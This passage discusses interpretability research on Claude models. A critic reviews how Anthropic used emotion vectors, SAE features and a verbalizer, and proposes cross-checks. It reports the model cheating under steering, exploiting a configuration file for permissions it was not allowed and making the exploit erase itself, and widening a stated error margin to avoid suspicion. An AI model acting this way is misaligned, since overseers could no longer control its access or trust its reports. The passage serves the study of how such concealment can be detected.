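Peiris also cites steering experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, but its writing showed no obvious desperation. Steering against "calm" also made it cheat more, and its writing then included capital letters and agitated interruptions. Emotional tone is therefore not a reliable sign of cheating, but an internal state that works like an emotion might still influence decisions without appearing in the text.

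Peiris's strongest point may be that Anthropic did not always report emotion vectors and SAE features together. For destructive actions, Anthropic used emotion vectors, SAE features and the verbalizer. For two episodes in which the model concealed wrongdoing, Anthropic reported SAE features and verbalizer descriptions but no emotion vectors. In one, the model exploited a configuration file to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have and made the exploit erase itself. In the other, it accidentally saw the correct answer to a task and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. For cheating after repeated failure, Anthropic reported emotion vectors but no SAE features.

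The proposed cross-check uses both tools on the same episodes. If features such as *strategic manipulation* are strongly active during concealment while the emotion vectors stay flat, the emotion vectors miss something important. For the cheating episodes, Peiris would check whether features related to cheating become active before, during or after the rise in the "desperate" vector. A third check would compare the concealment features with the emotion vectors by cosine similarity, which requires no new transcripts. Anthropic has already published such a comparison for the *unsafe and risky code* feature.

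These checks would take Anthropic little effort and could show whether monitoring emotions is enough to catch concealment, but they would provide less evidence about what the vectors mean. Inactive emotion vectors during concealment would not show that the "desperate" vector tracks situations in which the model is failing at a task, and active ones would not show that it tracks emotions, since situations and emotions tend to occur together. The order of events is also weak evidence about cause, because something earlier could have produced both signals. Peiris accepts that identifying what the model uses would take further intervention experiments.

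Almost any result could fit an explanation based on some description of the situation, just as almost any result could fit one based on some combination of emotions. A better test would use texts in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, such as stories about a calm character with no options left and a desperate one with several. Researchers could build separate vectors for the emotion and the situation from these texts, then steer the model with each. If only the vector for having no options increased cheating, the label *desperate* would be misleading as an explanation of the cheating, even if it described the original stories well.
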